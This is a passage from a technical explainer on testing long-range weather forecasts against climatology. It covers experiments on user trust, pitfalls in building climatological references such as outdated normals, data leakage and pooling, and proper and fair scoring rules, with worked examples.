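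A single error lowered the average rating by only about 0.4 points on the six-point scale. A lasting effect would matter more, and Joslyn and LeClerc found one in an earlier experiment (2012, cited by Burgeno and Joslyn). In it, 304 students managed a road maintenance company over 120 simulated nights, using forecasts of the overnight low to decide whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night in virtual money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $6,000. The average forecast error was 3.3°F for half of the nights and 6.5°F for the other half.

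Students trusted the more accurate forecasts more, but less so if they had seen the inaccurate ones first. Average trust in the accurate forecasts was 2.86 out of 5 among students who began with them and 2.36 among those who had first spent two simulated months with the inaccurate ones, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The second group also made worse decisions with the accurate forecasts. This is good evidence that poor forecasts can reduce trust in later, better ones from the same source, at least during an hour in a laboratory.

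Changes between forecasts did not have this cumulative effect. Burgeno and Joslyn grouped their rounds so that each fictitious provider was either always consistent or always inconsistent. Trust drifted up or down over six rounds, as they had expected, in only one of 24 groups. They suggest that the students blamed the particular forecast for changing, not the provider.

The changes in the forecast also gave the students useful information about uncertainty, which smoothing them out would have hidden. In the first experiment, the students expected a slightly wider range of snowfall after the forecast had changed. In the second, when the final forecast was four inches, they recommended closing 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it hadn't.

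### False alarms

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used the road-salting task to test whether false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. The 388 students who took part faced a $5,000 penalty for an unsalted road on a freezing night. Most of them had a computerised aid that recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached a threshold, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% depending on the student. Lower thresholds produced more false alarms, in which the aid recommended salting but the night stayed above freezing.

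False alarms made up 68% of the recommendations at the lowest threshold and 53% at the highest. Trust rose only modestly as they became less common, and the false-alarm level accounted for only about 3% of the variation in trust. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the researchers concluded the cry-wolf effect was significant but moderate in size. Decisions improved as the threshold rose to 30%, but reducing false alarms further by raising it to 40% made decisions worse, because the aid then failed to recommend salting on many nights when it was worth the cost.

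This experiment also shows why false alarms are a poor measure of negative skill, since a forecaster can produce many of them without making a mistake. The aid's probabilities were right on average, yet at the best threshold, which was the cost-loss ratio of 20%, 29 of its 45 recommendations were false alarms.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less consistent. Baker's 1991 analysis of hurricane evacuations suggested that most people who had left home unnecessarily would leave again in a later emergency. Farmers seem to have reacted more strongly in the experiment in *Weathering Climate Change*, where they used probabilistic forecasts to make decisions in games with real payments. Those who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real weather forecast service, as measured by a procedure that gives people a reason to state their true maximum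 price. Brief efforts to improve the farmers' understanding of probability had little effect on their decisions.

Errors in a game reduced the value that farmers placed on a separate, real service. If errors have a similar effect across lead times, bad week-four forecasts would make users value good week-one forecasts less, but the study did not compare lead times.

### Error is not the same as negative skill

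None of these experiments varied skill relative to climatology, so they don't directly test whether forecasts worse than climatology damage trust. Rauba and colleagues make that claim from skill scores alone. Inferring it from studies of errors, changes and false alarms requires two further assumptions.

One assumption is that users respond to the error a failing forecast adds, and not simply to the difficulty of forecasting far ahead. In the Chicago example, climatology was wrong by 9°F on average and the failing system by 12°F. Both might disappoint users who are used to errors of 3°F for tomorrow's high. If trust depends on the size of errors, replacing the failing forecast with climatology would help, but would remove only a quarter of the error.

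When researchers doubled the forecast errors in the road-salting experiment, they adjusted the stated probabilities of freezing to match. The probabilities were still calibrated, as they would be in a good forecast of less predictable weather, but students who saw them also trusted the forecasts less. Even an ideal system becomes less accurate as lead time increases, so it might lose some trust without ever doing worse than climatology.

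The other assumption is that distrust spreads to lead times at which the system is good. If people stop trusting only the week-four forecasts, they have learned something true and are better off. They are harmed if they also ignore a sound warning for tomorrow. The lasting distrust in the road-salting experiment and the farmers' lower bids suggest that this could happen. But the students had no reason to separate good forecasts from bad, because both came from the same source at the same lead time. People who see "tomorrow" and "in three weeks" on the screen can easily distinguish the two forecasts.

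A direct experiment would not be difficult. Every participant would receive the same skilful forecasts for the first week. For week four, one group would receive climatology, a second would receive a forecast known to be worse, and a third would receive no forecast. Everyone would see the outcomes. The researchers could then measure whether the second group relied less on the first-week forecasts than the climatology group did. Comparing the climatology group with the third group would show whether large but unavoidable errors also reduce that reliance.

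### Scepticism and stated uncertainty

Many users may already discount forecasts for distant dates. The radio host Robert Siegel said while interviewing Myers that he wouldn't be surprised if even the following Monday's forecast turned out wrong. Burgeno and Joslyn cite research suggesting that people have many sound intuitions about forecasts. The students in their own experiment relied on the later of two snow forecasts, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The later forecast was exactly right half the time and the earlier one only a quarter of the time, so the students could have learned to prefer the later one during the experiment.

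General scepticism would limit the loss of trust, since people who expect little are not easily disappointed, but they still wouldn't know what to believe instead. Someone who sees a 60% chance of rain for day 9 and lowers it to 45% is still well above any frequency that Bickel and Kim found at that lead time. To discount the forecast correctly, the user would need to know the climatological chance of about 21%, which the app left out.

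Stating the uncertainty may protect trust better. In the first road-salting experiment, some students saw only a temperature and others also saw the chance of freezing. Among those who began with the accurate forecasts, trust over the whole task averaged 2.14 out of 5 with the temperature alone, 2.58 with a percentage, and 2.82 when the same chance appeared as a number of days out of 100. The students who saw probabilities also made better decisions, and their decisions worsened less when the errors doubled.

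Students who were given probabilities trusted the forecasts more at first, but their trust fell about as much as the other groups' when the forecasts became less accurate. Among students who saw the inaccurate forecasts first, stating the chance of freezing made no significant difference to trust. Adding probabilities may therefore not restore users' trust in a provider whose forecasts have already disappointed them.

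The probabilities probably also have to be reliable to protect trust. In the road-salting experiments, freezing nights occurred about as often as the stated chances implied. In Burgeno and Joslyn's first snow experiment, half of the students saw a 30% to 60% chance of six inches or more, but that much snow fell in half of the rounds whatever the stated chance. The probabilities had no significant effect on trust, and the researchers suggest this may be because they were unreliable. A probabilistic forecast that is worse than climatology has faulty probabilities by definition, so they may not protect users' trust in it.

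## Building the climatological reference

To find the lead time at which a system becomes worse than climatology, testers must first turn the historical record into a forecast they can score. Their choices matter most where skill is close to zero. If the reference's error is 3% too large, the measured skill of a forecast with no information rises by about 0.03, which is enough to hide a small failure. A reference that contains information no forecaster had at the time can make a sound system appear to fail.

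Three studies show how practice varies. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher tested ECMWF's 32-day ensemble forecasts. In *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall*, Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues (2017) tested nine ensemble systems' forecasts of rain in northern tropical Africa. Rauba and colleagues tested their own model at lead times of up to 126 days. Two of the three took their climatology from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by feeding old observations into one fixed version of a forecasting model.

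| Choice | Buizza and Leutbecher | Vogel and colleagues | Rauba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Reanalysis | Rain gauges, with a separate satellite version | Reanalysis |
| Years | Previous 20 | Previous 30 (gauge version) | Previous 50 |
| Dates in each year | Five start dates, a week apart | Target date and 2 days either side | Start date and 3 days either side |
| Weighting | Equal | Equal | Recent years favoured |
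| Members | 100 | 150 (gauge version) | 200, drawn from about 350 |
| Length of each member | 32 days | 1 to 5 days, to match the rain total | The whole forecast |

### Observations, years and dates

Testers should build the reference from the same observations they use for scoring. Suppose a tester builds Chicago's climatology from one thermometer and scores forecasts against another that reads 2°F higher on average. Climatology's mean squared error rises from 121 to 125, and a forecast that just repeats the second thermometer's climatology gets a skill score of +0.03. Buizza and Leutbecher avoided this by using one reanalysis to correct the forecasts, build the climatology and score both. Vogel and colleagues found that satellites recorded slightly less rain than gauges, and built a separate climatology for each.

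A reanalysis can have errors, which a model trained on it may learn to reproduce. Rauba and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison of models using weather station observations as the reference, and the ranking stayed the same. Pérez-Zanón, Muñoz and Doblas-Reyes include the reference dataset among the choices that can significantly change a test's outcome.

The next choice is how many years to average. Random error in an average of n independent years multiplies climatology's expected squared error by 1 + 1/n. The same factor applies to the Brier score and to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares whole distributions with the outcome. A forecast that always gives the true climatology therefore has an expected skill score of 1/(n + 1), which is 0.09 against a ten-year reference, 0.03 against thirty years and 0.02 against fifty.

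Testers can get more readings from the same years by including neighbouring dates. Vogel and colleagues found that adding two days on either side made their climatology more accurate. Neighbouring days have similar weather, though, so each added reading helps less than an independent one would. If each day's departure from normal were 0.7 times the previous day's, plus random noise, the 150 readings in Vogel and colleagues' design would estimate the average only as well as 49 independent ones. The 100 readings in Buizza and Leutbecher's design, which are a week apart, would estimate it as well as about 88.

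A wider window also mixes different parts of the season. Buizza and Leutbecher's start dates span four weeks. In autumn, the warmer dates before the target roughly cancel the colder ones after it, so the average stays about right and the spread becomes slightly too wide. In the coldest part of winter, the dates on both sides are warmer, so the reference is too warm. Testers who need a wide window can subtract each date's normal from its readings and then add the target date's normal.

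### Old normals in a warming climate

Using more years reduces the noise but includes older weather, which is a poorer guide when the climate is changing. Suppose Chicago warms by 0.5°F per decade. The high on a single date has a standard deviation of 11°F, and we assume 2°F for a three-month average. The table gives the expected skill score, using squared errors, of a forecast that uses this year's true climatological average but no information about the coming weather.

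| Reference | Single day | Three-month average |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 10 years | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Average of the last 15 years | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Average of the last 30 years | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Average of 30 years that ended ten years ago | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Straight line through the last 30 years, extended to this year | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Smaller numbers in the table indicate a better reference. For a single day, the trend is tiny compared with the ordinary variation, so thirty years of data work better than ten or fifteen. Averaging over three months removes most of the variation but none of the trend, and outdated normals then give the forecast an unearned 0.31. The straight line follows the trend but adds noise, because the tester has to estimate its slope. Using many years but weighting recent ones more heavily, as Rauba and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise, although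 the best weights depend on the variable and the averaging period.

American seasonal outlooks from the 1990s show the effect of old normals. *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) examined forecasts issued every month for four years for 102 areas of the United States. Each outlook gave the probabilities that the temperature for a coming month or three-month season would fall in the coldest, middle or warmest third of the 1961–90 record. Climatology gave each third a probability of 33%.

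The weather of 1995–98 was warmer than that record. Wilks's figures imply that temperatures fell in its warmest third in 44 to 49% of cases, depending on the lead time, and in its coldest third in 23 to 26%. The forecasters gave the warmest third an average probability of only 34 or 35%. Their outlooks distinguished well between cases in which warmth was more and less likely, but had very low skill scores, mostly because the probabilities were centred too cold. Wilks reports that the forecasters had recognised this problem and begun to allow for the changing climate.

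A forecaster who knew only the new frequencies could have beaten the old normals by issuing the same forecast for every season 4.5 to 12.5 months ahead: 23% for the coldest third, 29% for the middle and 48% for the warmest. The skill score would have been about 0.07, based on the ranked probability score, which Wilks used for the three categories.

Nobody knew those frequencies in advance. A long-term trend may not explain all of the warmth, because four years is a short period and this one included the strong El Niño of 1997–98. The excess also varied by region. At these longest lead times, temperatures fell in the warmest third about 60% of the time in the north-west but only 34% in the north-central states, so a single national correction would have been wrong for both.

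*Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections* distinguishes between skill from initial conditions and skill from outside influences on the climate, including a shift in climatology. A user who relies on old normals benefits from a forecast that includes the warming, but could get most of that benefit from recent records at no cost. The reference should therefore include the warming too.

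### Excluding the target year and later data

If testers include the outcomes being scored when they calculate the climatology, its error will be too small. For an average of n years that includes the target year, the expected squared error is (1 − 1/n) times the natural variance, instead of (1 + 1/n) times. With twenty years of data, a forecast that matches the true climatology then has a skill score of −0.05 and appears to fail. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn that the problem grows as the sample shrinks, because the climatology increasingly resembles the data used for the test.

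Excluding the target year solves that problem but can leave later years in the reference. Vogel and colleagues had satellite estimates only from 1998 to 2014, so for each test year they used all the others. Their satellite reference for 2007 included seven later years. In a changing climate, this gives climatology a small advantage over anything available at the time. Their gauge reference avoided this by using only earlier years.

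Later data can also enter through corrections to the forecasts, and this favours the system under test. *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2021) examined this in El Niño forecasts from nine climate models. Most were reforecasts (or hindcasts), forecasts for past dates made with a current system. The models drift towards their own average climate as a forecast proceeds, so testers usually subtract each model's average drift for the month and lead time.

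Risbey and colleagues compared two versions of this correction for forecasts from 1999 onwards. The "fair" version used the drift from 1982 to 1998, which a forecaster could have known. The "unfair" version used the drift from the test period itself. At a lead time of six months, the unfair forecasts were closer to the observed temperature more often than the fair ones for almost every model, and for some models they were closer in 80% of the comparisons. In one model, the fair forecasts were about 1°C too warm on average, which is twice the departure from normal that defines an El Niño.

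Leaving out the target year and the three years on either side made almost no difference, because the remaining years still contained information about the later period's drift. For nearly all the models, the advantage from the unfair method grew with lead time, so the method is most likely to hide a failure at long lead times, where failures are most likely. The choice of method also changed the ranking. Two models were among the best under the unfair method and among the worst under the fair one.

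Risbey and colleagues accept that the unfair method can indicate how skilful a model might be without its biases. It can't show what users would have received. To test that, the same cut-off date needs to apply to the climatology and to every correction of the forecasts. The cut-off can move forward during the test. The models did better when Risbey and colleagues updated the correction before each forecast, using only earlier data, than when they kept the correction from 1982–98 throughout.

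### Members and whole sequences

A climatological reference with fewer members has a worse expected CRPS. With m members drawn independently from the climatological distribution, the expected CRPS is 1 + 1/m times that of the full distribution. Buizza and Leutbecher compared 51 forecast members with about 100 climatological ones, so at long lead times even an ideal forecast would have had a skill score of about −0.01. Rauba and colleagues used 200 members for both their model and climatology in their long-range test, which removes this difference. Drawing more members helps only until the tester has used all the independent weather in the record.

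If the test includes averages or totals over several days, each member of the reference should be an unbroken sequence from a past year. Suppose a tester builds a reference for Chicago's average high over a week by drawing each of the seven days from a different year. Warm and cold days then largely cancel, and the weekly average has a standard deviation of about 4°F. The correct figure is about 8°F if each day's departure from normal is 0.7 times the previous day's plus noise. Measured against the tester's narrow reference, the correct climatology has a CRPS skill score of about +0.07.

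Whole sequences avoid this and keep each lead time in the right season. A sequence that begins on 4 December in a past year reaches 25 December on day 21, as the real forecast does. The tester can then calculate a weekly average, a ten-day rain total or the number of freezing nights in the same way for the forecast and the reference.

### Pooling places with different climates

Even if each place's climatology is carefully built, combining the places before calculating the reference can make a forecast that only repeats local climatology look skilful. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 90% in another, and a forecaster always states each town's own frequency. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.09. A reference forecast of 50% everywhere, the pooled frequency, scores 0.25. The forecaster therefore gets a skill score of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64 for knowing which town is wetter.

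Hamill and Juras demonstrated this with an imaginary planet with two islands and unpredictable weather. Each island's daily high varied randomly around its own average, and each 100-member forecast was drawn at random from that island's distribution. The event being forecast was a temperature above zero. When the islands had the same climate, the pooled skill was zero, as it should be. As they moved the two averages apart, three common measures of skill all rose, although the forecasts contained no information about any particular day.

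Their second experiment showed that pooling also gives some places more weight than others. Forecasts were worthless for the first island and good for the second. The event was now a high above 2, and the researchers then made it more common on the second island by making temperatures there more variable. They used the equitable threat score, which measures how well yes-or-no forecasts match events after allowing for chance hits.

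| Event frequency on the second island | Score, first island | Score, second island | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 26% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

In the second case, the island with the worthless forecasts had almost no effect on the pooled score, because the other island supplied over 98% of the correctly forecast events.

The effect was large in real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras scored one-to-two-day forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain across the United States for every January and February from 1979 to 2003. The pooled threat score was 0.415. When they divided the country into six groups by how often such rain occurs and averaged the groups' scores, the result was about 0.28. The same cause applies to tests against climatology weeks ahead, and to pooling across seasons or times of day, but the size of the gap does not carry over to those longer-range tests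 because these were short-range forecasts under a different score.

The simplest remedy Hamill and Juras suggest is to calculate climatology's score with each place's own frequency and then add up the scores. This removes the false skill in the two-town example, but places where the event is more uncertain still count for more. Another remedy is to calculate a skill score for each place and average them. Suppose a system's skill is +0.3 where the frequency of rain is 50% and −0.5 where it is 10%. Adding up the Brier scores first gives an overall skill of +0.09, whereas averaging the two skill scores gives −0.10. The first figure describes the total error and the second describes the average place, so testers should say which they used. Averages of skill scores are also sensitive to outliers when each place has few cases.

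Testers can also define the event locally, for example as a temperature above each place's own median, so that it is equally common everywhere. This may not answer a user's question about a fixed threshold such as freezing. Whatever the method, Hamill and Juras recommend first running climatological forecasts through the whole calculation to check that they score zero. In the two-town example, they would score 0.64.

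Some pooling is harmless. Vogel and colleagues considered this warning when they pooled neighbouring dates in their climatology, and reasoned that the climate hardly changes within two days.

### When climatology is too easy to beat

Climatology ignores today's weather, which a naive forecast can also use. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, notes general agreement that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. The best mixture of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either alone, so forecasts get lower skill scores when measured against it. Murphy was surprised that this result, already decades old, had affected practice so little.

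The best mixture depends on the correlation between today's departure from normal and the target day's. If the correlation is 0.5, the best mixture predicts half of today's departure. The table gives the expected squared errors, scaled so that climatology's is 1.

| Correlation | Persistence | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
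| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Persistence beats climatology only when the correlation is above 0.5. At long lead times, a system can therefore beat persistence and still be much worse than climatology. A mixture of the two never does worse than climatology if the tester knows the correlation. If climatology has a squared error of 1, a system with a squared error of 0.7 has a skill score of 0.30 against climatology, but only 0.07 against the mixture when the correlation is 0.5.

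For air temperature several weeks ahead, the choice between climatology and the mixture hardly matters. If the correlation from one day to the next is 0.7, the mixture's squared error after a week is less than 1% lower than climatology's. The choice matters more for variables that change slowly. If the correlation of an ocean temperature from month to month is 0.9, the mixture halves climatology's squared error three months ahead.

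Risbey and colleagues used a benchmark of this kind, a linear regression fitted to past observations that predicts the El Niño temperature from its current value. Under the fair corrections, the climate models were generally no better than the regression, and some were slightly worse. Such a model could still meet the minimum requirement of passing a test against climatology, but its users could have done about as well with the regression.

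Where the climate has a strong trend, a fixed climatology can be too weak a reference even for the minimum requirement. Suckling and Smith (2013), in *An evaluation of decadal probability forecasts from state-of-the-art climate models*, tested forecasts of global average temperature up to about ten years ahead. Their alternative reference, Dynamic Climatology, adds past temperature changes to the latest observed temperature. For a forecast three years ahead, each three-year change in the record produces one ensemble member. Both the climate models and Dynamic Climatology beat a fixed climatology, but Dynamic Climatology often beat the models.

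The global average varies little from year to year compared with its trend, so the starting point helps a great deal. The same method would work badly for Chicago's Christmas high, because it would start from the previous Christmas's temperature and carry forward that day's full departure from normal, as persistence does. For daily weather several weeks ahead, an up-to-date local climatology is the right reference for the minimum requirement. For seasonal averages and slow variables, testers should add the mixture or a trend-aware reference. Suckling and Smith caution that a method built only on past observations may fail once the climate moves outside the range of the record, and they expect physical models to do better eventually.

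## Choosing and computing the score

Testers score the system and the climatology reference against the same outcomes and compare the two averages. A system can do better than climatology on one score and worse on another, so testers should choose the score before they see any results. Lower values are better for all six standard scores in the table.

| Score | Formula for one forecast | What it covers | Main weakness |
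|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | (f − y)², where f is the forecast value and y the outcome | A single value | Ignores stated uncertainty, and a few large errors can dominate |
| Brier score | (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not | One event | Covers only one threshold |
| Ranked probability score | Sum over the categories of (P − O)², where P and O are the forecast and observed cumulative values | Ordered categories, such as below, near and above normal | Ignores where in a category the outcome fell |
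| CRPS | ∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx, where F(x) is the forecast probability of x or less and O(x) is 1 if the outcome is x or less and 0 if not | A whole distribution | Extremes have little influence |
| Logarithmic (ignorance) score | −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability or density given to the outcome | A whole distribution or an event | Infinite if the outcome had a probability of zero |
| Quantile score | α(y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − α)(q − y) if it is below, where q is the forecast quantile and α its level | One quantile, such as the 90th percentile | Ignores the rest of the distribution |

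The formulas give the score for one forecast, and testers average the scores over many forecasts. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold and has the same unit as the variable, such as °F.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a score as strictly proper if only the true distribution achieves the best expected value. The CRPS and the logarithmic score are strictly proper for whole distributions, and the Brier and ranked probability scores are strictly proper for the event or category probabilities they evaluate. Mean squared error is not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to all forecast distributions with the same mean. An ensemble whose mean beats climatology on squared error may still have a badly wrong spread.

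Raw Brier scores can look impressive when an event is rare. If the event happens 1% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.0100 and climatology scores 0.0099. Both are close to the perfect score of 0, and only comparing them shows that the forecaster is slightly worse than climatology.

For extremes, the quantile score penalizes misses more heavily on one side than the other. If the forecast 90th percentile is 50°F, a high of 60°F gets a penalty of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a high of 40°F gets a penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1. This makes the expected penalty lowest when the outcome exceeds the forecast value one time in ten. Testers should score every day, because if they scored only the days on which an extreme occurred, a forecaster who predicted extremes every day would get the best score.

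### A three-category forecast by hand

Suppose a system gives probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% to the three equally common ranges of Chicago's Christmas high: 27°F or below, 29 to 37°F, and 39°F or above. Its cumulative probabilities are 0.20, 0.50 and 1, and climatology's are 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

If the day turns out warm, the observed cumulative values are 0, 0 and 1. The system's ranked probability score is 0.20² + 0.50² + 0² = 0.29, and climatology's is (1/3)² + (2/3)² + 0² = 0.56. The same calculation gives the scores for the other outcomes.

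| Outcome | System | Climatology |
|---|---|---|
| 27°F or below | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 29 to 37°F | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 39°F or above | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The system scores better than climatology only when the day is warm, so its average skill over many such forecasts depends on how often warm days occur. If the three outcomes occur at the stated frequencies of 20%, 30% and 50%, the system averages 0.41 and climatology 0.46, which gives a skill score of +0.10. If each outcome occurs a third of the time, the averages are 0.49 and 0.44, and the skill score is −0.10.

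Some versions of this score divide the sum by the number of categories minus one, which leaves the skill score unchanged.

Errors in preparing the probabilities can matter more than errors in the score's arithmetic. Horat and Lerch (2023), in *Deep learning for post-processing global probabilistic forecasts on sub-seasonal time scales*, examined the ECMWF forecasts used as a baseline in an international forecasting competition. The rainfall probabilities for the three categories did not always add up to 1, because the organisers' code mishandled missing values. Testers should check these sums before scoring. They also need suitable category boundaries. If a model runs 3°F too warm, boundaries taken from observations put too many of its members in the warm category. The baseline instead used boundaries from the model's own reforecasts.

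### The CRPS of a small ensemble by hand

If four ensemble members forecast highs of 38, 40, 44 and 46°F and the actual high is 36°F, the integral becomes a sum over the intervals between these values.

| Interval | Forecast probability F | Observed value O | (F − O)² | Multiplied by width (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 36°F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 to 38°F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.000 |
| 38 to 40°F | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5625 | 1.125 |
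| 40 to 44°F | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.000 |
| 44 to 46°F | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Above 46°F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The CRPS is the total of the last column, 4.25°F. A shorter formula gives the same result for any ensemble of m members:

CRPS = A − S ÷ m²

Here A is the average distance between the members and the outcome, and S is the sum of the distances between members, counting each pair once. In the example, A is (2 + 4 + 8 + 10) ÷ 4 = 6 and S is 2 + 6 + 8 + 4 + 6 + 2 = 28, so the CRPS is 6 − 28/16 = 4.25°F.

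The climatology forecast in this example uses five past highs of 20, 25, 35, 40 and 45°F, though a real test would use many more. A is 8.2 and S is 130, so climatology scores 8.2 − 130/25 = 3.0°F, which is better than the system's score that year. If the system issues the same forecast the next year and the high is 45°F, the system scores 1.75°F and climatology scores 6.8°F.

Over the two years, the forecasts' average error is 3.0°F and climatology's is 4.9°F, so the skill score is 1 − 3.0/4.9 = +0.39. Calculating a skill score for each year and averaging the two gives (−0.42 + 0.74) ÷ 2 = +0.16. The first method is correct, because averaging single-case skill scores can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs.

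### When good scores disagree

An overconfident system can pass on one proper score and fail on another. Roberts and Leutbecher (2024), in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, use a formula for the expected CRPS of a forecast with a normal distribution, no bias and a constant spread:

CRPS = (ε ÷ √π) × (√(2 + 2s²) − s)

We write ε for the typical error of the ensemble average, and s for the ensemble's spread divided by ε. Suppose the ensemble average for Chicago three weeks ahead has a typical error of 9.9°F, compared with 11°F for climatology, and the ensemble's spread is 6.9°F. The spread should equal the typical error, so it is 30% too small, and s is about 0.7.

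| Score | System | Climatology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the average | 98 | 121 | Skill score of +0.19 |
| CRPS | 5.7°F | 6.2°F | Skill score of +0.08 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.88 | 3.82 | Worse by 0.06 nats |

Squared error does not penalize the narrow spread, the CRPS penalizes it moderately, and the logarithmic score penalizes it heavily. This system would therefore become worse than climatology at a shorter lead time under the logarithmic score than under the other two.

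The logarithmic score depends only on the probability a forecast gave to what happened. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2007) concludes that it is effectively the only proper score with this property. However, the score is infinite if that probability was zero. Chicago's 59°F in 2023 had a probability of zero in the 1991–2020 record, so that one day would give climatology an infinite average, and any forecast with a finite average would beat it. Testers therefore need to fit a smooth distribution to the record and to the ensemble before scoring, and the result depends partly on the fit.

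The CRPS is a sensible main score for a whole forecast distribution because it doesn't require fitting one. Buizza and Leutbecher chose it for *The Forecast Skill Horizon* partly because an earlier estimate of predictability based on information theory had needed ensembles of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 members. Testers can add the Brier score for thresholds that matter to users and the logarithmic score to check for overconfidence.

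### Why correlations and hit rates are not enough

Anomaly correlation measures whether forecast and observed departures from normal go up and down together. It multiplies each forecast departure by the corresponding observed one, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of (sum of squared forecast departures × sum of squared observed departures). The result lies between −1 and 1, and tripling every forecast departure does not change it.

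The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives an example of ten temperature forecasts for a place where the normal is 14°C. Their anomaly correlation is 0.904. Their mean squared error is 10, compared with 50.8 for climatology, so the skill score is +0.80. Tripling each forecast's departure from normal leaves the correlation at 0.904 but raises the mean squared error to 115.6 and lowers the skill score to −1.28.

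When forecasts have no average bias, the skill score on squared errors is 2ra − a², where r is the correlation and a is the typical size of the forecast departures from climatology relative to the observed ones. A single model run with realistic variability has an a of 1, so it needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat climatology. At a correlation of 0.3, its skill score is −0.40. Anomaly correlation can't be used to compare a forecast with climatology, because climatology always forecasts a departure of zero, which makes its own anomaly correlation zero divided by zero.

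Hit-rate measures have a similar fault. The Heidke skill score counts how often the outcome falls in the category that the forecast favoured:

Heidke score = 100 × (share correct − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

With three equally likely categories, chance gives a third correct, so the Heidke score runs from −50 to 100, as the Climate Prediction Center explains. Suppose the favoured category is always one of the two outer ones and is correct 40% of the time, while the other two each occur 30% of the time. The Heidke score is 10 whatever probabilities the forecaster stated, but the ranked probability skill score is +0.01 if the stated probabilities were 40%, 30% and 30%, and −0.67 if they were 90%, 5% and 5%.

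Climatology gives all three categories the same probability, so it has no most likely category to count as right or wrong. The Climate Prediction Center reports a separate score for forecasts that depart from equal chances.

### The penalty on small ensembles

The CRPS penalty for a small climatological sample applies to small forecast ensembles too. For any pair of members, let E be the average distance between them over many forecasts. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, show that the expected CRPS with m members is

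CRPS with m members = CRPS with unlimited members + E ÷ 2m

In a reliable ensemble the outcome behaves like another member, so its average distance from any member is also E. The expected CRPS is then E − E/2 = E/2 with unlimited members, and 1 + 1/m times that with m members. The same factor applies to the Brier and ranked probability scores of a reliable ensemble.

The next table shows the effect on a system that has no information but draws its members from the correct climatology.

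| Members | CRPS skill score against full climatology | CRPS skill score against 100 climatological members | Underlying skill needed to score above zero against full climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10 | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 51 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The penalty matters most when testers use reforecasts, which often have few members. In the data that Horat and Lerch used, the reforecasts had 11 members and the forecasts for 2020 had 51. A reliable system with an underlying skill of +0.05 would score −0.04 with 11 members and +0.03 with 51. Testers who didn't know about the penalty might conclude that the system had improved.

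The logarithmic score also favours larger ensembles. In *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014) found this bias for normal distributions fitted to the ensemble members and derived a version of the score without it.

### Fair scores

A fair score removes the effect of ensemble size by changing one divisor:

fair CRPS = A − S ÷ (m(m − 1))

For the four-member ensemble and a high of 36°F, this is 6 − 28/12 = 3.67°F instead of 4.25°F. The fair Brier score is (p − o)² − p(1 − p) ÷ (m − 1), where p is the share of members that forecast the event. The fair ranked probability score is the sum of the fair Brier scores for the cumulative categories. All of these formulas require at least two members.

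Testers need to score the ensemble and climatology the same way. Over the two years in the example, the ordinary CRPS gave a skill score of +0.39. Using the fair CRPS for both the ensemble and the five-member climatology gives +0.33. Using it for only the ensemble gives +0.51, because the ordinary CRPS still penalizes climatology for its small sample.

Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* shows that ordinary scores also favour overconfident ensembles. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, a two-member ensemble gets the best expected ordinary CRPS when it is drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.38. The best standard deviation is 0.63 for four members and 0.79 for eight. Under the fair CRPS, it is 1 for any ensemble size. A developer who tunes a small ensemble on the ordinary score may therefore make it too narrow.

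The fair versions assume that members are independent draws from one distribution. Ferro considers this a good approximation for many weather ensembles, because chaos soon separates the members. He also shows that no useful fair score exists for some kinds of dependence.

An older correction for categories changes the reference instead. Müller, Appenzeller and colleagues (2005), in *A Debiased Ranked Probability Skill Score*, addressed the bias against small ensembles by drawing as many climatological members as the system has. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2007), in *The discrete Brier and ranked probability skill scores*, replaced the random draws with a formula:

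debiased skill score = 1 − system's score ÷ (climatology's score + D)

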